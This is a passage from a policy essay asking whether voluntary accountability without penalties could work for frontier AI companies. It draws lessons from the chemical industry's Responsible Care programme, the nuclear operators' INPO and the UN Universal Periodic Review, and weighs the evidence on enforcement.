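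On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations. According to Gallagher, they would pre-empt state AI laws without requiring companies to have safety frameworks or submit to independent verification. If Congress adopted them, frameworks could become voluntary again in the United States. Companies would still have duties in Europe, and state attorneys general might still be able to sue over deception, depending on how broadly Congress worded the pre-emption.

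The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would both go further than that plan, because each would let the government block dangerous models.

The midterm elections have changed the prospects for all of these proposals. Swenson reports that Democrats won control of Congress while stressing the need to regulate AI, and that Trump has said he is open to more guardrails. Trump can still veto a bill. The new Congress meets in January 2027, the same month New York's law is due to take effect.

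## Has answerability without penalties worked elsewhere?

Long before AI companies began, governments and other industries were explaining themselves to people who couldn't punish them. The arrangement seems to have worked best among American nuclear operators, but they also answered to an insurer and a powerful regulator. American chemical companies ran a similar programme with almost no threat of punishment, and their pollution fell no faster than that of companies that didn't join.

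### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and by 1990 only 14% had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme it required every member to adopt.

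Members agreed to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

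*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other companies. It used the emissions reports that American factories have to file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. They took the weights from the rules on accidental spills, under which a company must report one pound of the most toxic chemicals but can spill up to 5,000 pounds of the mildest. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in that year, and scored each plant on the difference:

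relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size. If the score fell from one year to the next, the company was improving faster than its sector.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and, in the main analysis, improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the study is weak evidence that the programme did harm, but it contains no sign that the programme helped. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large cut in pollution that Responsible Care did not cause. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures for members only. Its *Responsible Care Environmental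 Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports a 45% fall in sulphur oxides since 2017.

King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for protection. If outsiders can't tell a careful member from a careless one, both get the same credit for belonging. They also acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and only appeared to pollute more.

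Later research on the programme's early years found that it increased pollution but reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. The main estimate in the same researchers' *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) was that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants, though another method gave an effect less than a quarter as large.

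One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and injures its staff, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. A company therefore has its own reasons to follow good advice about explosions. If this is right, sharing safety practices should help AI companies most with failures that hurt the company itself, such as agents damaging its computer systems, and least with risks that fall mainly on people outside it.

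### What certification added

The association announced in 2002 that outside auditors would have to certify every member, and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at 821 plants, some owned by members and some not, and found that the requirement had no measurable effect on pollution. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect.

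A 2013 draft of the pollution study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado suggests why certification might achieve so little. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but did not require its emissions to be low. Another possible reason is that certification may have had less left to improve, because the law covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988.

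The auditors under the White House accord will also examine companies' internal controls, so their audits could have the same weakness.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators feared that one more accident at any plant could ruin them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, and described a process with several stages:

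1. About 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, visit each site every two years. They spend two weeks there and grade it from 1 (best) to 5.
2. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the operators' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. Anyone whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.
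3. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the sites that got a 1.
4. The operators' shared insurer sees the ratings and charges less for well-run sites. Its board would quickly discuss dropping any operator that left INPO.

The people in the private room understand the technology, so an executive can't easily mislead them. They also want the weak plants to improve and may lend staff to help. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one utility executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

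Embarrassment was not always enough to make an operator fix its problems. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which kept pressing for changes. INPO's concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Other operators concluded in 1988 that INPO had power, but it had needed the NRC to close the plant.

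According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO can still take a stubborn company's case to the board and, if that fails, suspend the company's membership. When INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that the operator hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC knows. The insurer now gets copies of the inspection reports, whereas in 2011 it could only read the ratings at INPO's office.

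Suppose AI companies had a body like INPO, and its inspectors gave Larkfield a 4 because testers got past L8's filter in nine days. Larkfield's chief executive would have to defend the launch to rivals who know how long such repairs take. His insurer would read the same report and raise the premium. If he still did nothing, a regulator could stop him from running L8. INPO therefore comes close to supplying all five links of the test for an accountability mechanism, but only by adding penalties to answerability.

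The public sees none of these grades. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is a real drawback of openness, and the Peach Bottom case suggests that secret findings can change conduct if they reach somebody with the power to act. But secrecy makes INPO hard to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of its inspections as too lenient and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

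American nuclear plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, but it is uncertain how much credit INPO deserves. Every operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and government oversight also tightened after the same accident. Operators also have a financial reason to avoid emergency shutdowns, since recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million, as an INPO executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is stronger than the evidence that INPO made plants safer.

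### Governments reviewing governments

In the Universal Periodic Review, United Nations member states examine each other's human rights records, with no insurer or regulator to enforce the process. A state presents its record, other states question it and make recommendations, and the state decides which to accept. At its next review, some years later, it reports on what it has done.

States act on many of the recommendations they receive in the Universal Periodic Review. *Beyond promises* (2014), a study by UPR Info, a group that follows the process, found that states had fully or partly implemented 48% of recommendations within two and a half years, and 55% of those they had accepted. In 2016, *Ten years of the Universal Periodic Review*, from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, put the total at nearly 50,000 recommendations, with about half at least partly implemented.

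These figures probably overstate the effect of the reviews. A government may already be drafting a law against domestic violence when a friendly state recommends one. If it accepts the recommendation and passes the law, that counts as a success even though the review changed nothing. States can also accept the easy recommendations and turn down the hard ones. All 193 member states go through the process, so researchers have no unreviewed states to compare them with.

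Other research doesn't settle the question. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) found that reviewers' recommendations reflect how well or badly a state behaves, not mere politeness, but it does not claim that behaviour improves afterwards. Carraro, in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, examines whether the reviews create pressure, teach states anything and produce practical advice, but measures people's perceptions of the process, which are weaker evidence than a change in conduct.

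The review lacks most of what helped INPO. It has many members, one state's abuses rarely damage another's interests, and nobody can put a comparable number on a recommendation to "improve prison conditions". Its main advantage is that it recurs, so a minister who promises a reform knows that other governments can ask about it at the next review. AI companies face no regular public session at which anyone can bring up their earlier answers.

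### Do penalties work better?

The comparison between Responsible Care and INPO seems to show that self-regulation needs punishment to work. King and Lenox similarly suggested that it may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders". King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks.

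Research on public services is less encouraging about penalties. *Social Accountability and Service Delivery Effectiveness* (Aston and Zimmer Santos, 2022) examined 11 reviews of earlier research and 35 cases in which citizens' groups pressed for better schools, clinics and other services. It covered formal penalties, such as dismissal or a lawsuit, and social ones, such as naming and shaming. The 11 reviews contained plenty of theory about why penalties should work but little evidence that they did.

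Aston and Zimmer Santos found a likely link between penalties and some short-term improvement, such as more staff or better buildings, in half of the 35 cases. The improvements almost never lasted. Close to half of the cases also involved serious harm, including reprisals against whistleblowers, damaged morale and less transparency. About a quarter of the cases were collaborative for a time or in some places, and on average collaboration went slightly better than punishment.

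This is a reason not to expect too much from a fine, but the evidence has limits. The role of penalties was often unclear, and the people punished were mostly absent nurses and teachers, officials, and contractors. Docking a nurse's pay doesn't give her clinic more medicine, whereas a frontier AI company can usually afford the safeguard it has neglected. Aston and Zimmer Santos also found that penalties were more promising where an oversight agency had legal authority and the capacity to use it, and where government leaders supported the effort. INPO had similar advantages, since the NRC backed it and chief executives wanted it to succeed.

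The harm to transparency is the finding most relevant to AI companies, whose risk disclosures opponents have already quoted in lawsuits. INPO's members accept harsh inspections partly because they agree to keep the reports out of litigation.

### Which conditions do AI companies meet?

Four conditions seem to have helped INPO. The other two programmes met them less fully, and so do AI companies.

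| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Universal Periodic Review | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No: 130 to 160 in the study | Yes: 26 operators in 2011, 22 members now | No: 193 states | Yes: twelve with frameworks in December 2025 |
| One member's accident harms the rest | Partly, through the industry's reputation | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
| Comparable measurements | Yes for emissions, but the codes set no targets | Yes | No | Mostly no |
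| An outside body able to punish | Environmental regulators, but not for breaking the codes | Yes: the NRC, with an insurer adding pressure | No | In part: Europe and some American states |

AI companies are few enough for their chief executives to fit in one room, but they have less reason to help each other than nuclear operators had when INPO began. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator had little to gain from a neighbour's failure. An AI company can win customers when a rival gets into trouble. The attack on Hugging Face prompted calls for stricter rules on the whole industry, but California sued only OpenAI. A much worse accident might give the companies a stronger sense of shared danger.

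Measurement is a harder problem. INPO can compare plants on radiation exposure and safety system performance, and most plants use one of a few known designs. AI companies set their own thresholds and design many of their own tests. METR's assessment of four companies on the same question is the closest equivalent to a common grade, but taking part was voluntary. AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. A two-year inspection cycle suits a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company may release several generations of models between inspections.

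In Europe, the European Commission acts as something like a background regulator for AI companies. In the United States, no federal agency has a role like the NRC's, and insurers are withdrawing. Rival companies can't easily take over this role, because competition law often limits how far they may penalise each other.

The Deepwater Horizon commission warns about leaving that gap open. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

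Even INPO may struggle to recruit newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Established operators remember what Three Mile Island did to the industry, but a startup that has never run a plant may see only another set of rules. A voluntary body for AI would have the same difficulty with each new developer, and only compulsory membership, like FINRA's, would remove it.
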